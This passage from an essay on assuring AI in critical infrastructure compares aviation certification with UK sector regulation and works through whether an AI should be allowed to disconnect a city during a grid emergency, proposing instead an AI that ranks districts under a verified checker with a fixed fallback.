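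The process also applies to components, and proofs about a component may not make a whole encounter between aircraft safe, as was the case with the ACAS Xu networks. The EASA proposal leaves out level 3, where no pilot can be relied on to correct a mistake. Conventional automation has gone further. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can land some light aircraft after the pilot becomes incapacitated.

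### Gaps between sectors

A water company or a railway can't use aviation's approval process, and each has its own regulator. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) presents proposals from techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology companies. The association calls on the government to map where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it. It also wants regulators to publish shared expectations for assurance, and to work with industry on criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards.

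A supplier that sells the same forecasting model to an electricity network, a railway and a water company may have to prepare different evidence for three regulators. If the electricity network discovers a fault, the other two customers may not hear about it. Buckley proposes extending existing incident-reporting systems to cover AI, which would help only if regulators also shared reports across sectors.

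techUK speaks for industry, and its members would benefit from evidence that they could reuse and from avoiding a new AI regulator. Buckley prefers to rely on existing sector regulators and argues that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill isn't the place to regulate AI. Existing regulators do understand the hazards in their own sectors. But reusable evidence can only describe the model, such as its training data and test results. Each operator still has to work out what an error would do in its own system. The same bad forecast might waste electricity in one company and leave firefighters without water pressure in another.

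### An AI that may disconnect a city

In continental Europe, relays disconnect customers without human approval if the grid loses so much generation that its frequency falls to 49 hertz. The relays follow fixed thresholds, and by 48 hertz they can have disconnected nearly half of demand. Suppose a grid operator wants to add an AI that predicts a collapse earlier and disconnects one city to prevent it.

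Both acting and waiting can kill people. Suppose disconnecting the city kills 2 people on average, for instance because a home ventilator's battery runs out, and a national blackout kills 100. If disconnecting the city always prevented the blackout, it would save lives on average whenever the chance of a blackout exceeded 2%. But at a 2% chance, 49 out of 50 disconnections would be unnecessary. The AI would also have to estimate very small probabilities correctly, because if the true chance were 0.2%, disconnecting the city would kill ten people for each one it saved.

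If disconnection worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 4%. In a cascade of excessive voltage, disconnection might not work or might even make matters worse. The AI would therefore have to recognise the type of emergency as well as its severity.

Safety integrity levels fit this case badly because they limit only failures to act, on the assumption that acting is safe. IEC 61511 requires a limit on false trips but lets the plant's operator choose it, and the standard covers process plants, not grids. For the city, someone would have to set and justify limits on both failures to act and false trips.

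The two limits need different evidence. To show that false disconnections occur no more than once in ten years, the operator needs 30 years without one. It could collect these in one year by running the AI on 30 similar grids without connecting it to any circuit breakers. To show that the AI misses no more than one collapse in 100, the operator needs 300 emergencies without a miss, but the Iberian blackout was the first of its kind in Europe. A simulator could create more emergencies, but its accuracy would be limited by how well engineers understand the grid. Even after the inquiry, the data on how many small solar installations had disconnected came from one inverter company.

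Requiring a human to approve each disconnection wouldn't solve the problem. For the first 19 seconds of the Iberian cascade, the recorded loss was 355 MW, about 1.4% of Spain's demand. Few operators would have approved disconnecting a city over a loss that small. One second later the loss had passed 2,000 MW, and only six seconds remained to act. Operators could decide beforehand when to enable the AI, for example on a morning when the voltage is unstable, but they couldn't judge the disconnection itself in time.

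If an AI decided when to disconnect a city from the grid, the joint nuclear paper would put it among the uses where failure is serious and nobody has time to check the output. If the AI wrongly disconnected the city, no conventional system could correct the error before people lost power. On present evidence, a grid operator should not let the AI make this decision.

A grid operator could let an AI choose which districts the relays disconnect during a power shortage. The choice matters because a district with many solar panels may be supplying power at midday, and disconnecting it would make the shortage worse. Every few minutes, the AI would rank the districts by how much power they were using. A simple verified program would reject any list that included a hospital's supply or that, according to meters on the lines, fell short of the required reduction. If the program rejected a list, the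 relays would use a fixed one instead. An AI error could leave the wrong district without power for an hour, but it couldn't start a disconnection or prevent one.

Under this arrangement, the grid operator loses the chance to stop some collapses early, but can recover part of that benefit by using the AI's predictions as advice. On the day of the Iberian blackout, a reliable warning when the voltage first became unstable could have given people up to two hours to prepare. A false alarm would have made some extra work for them without disconnecting anyone.
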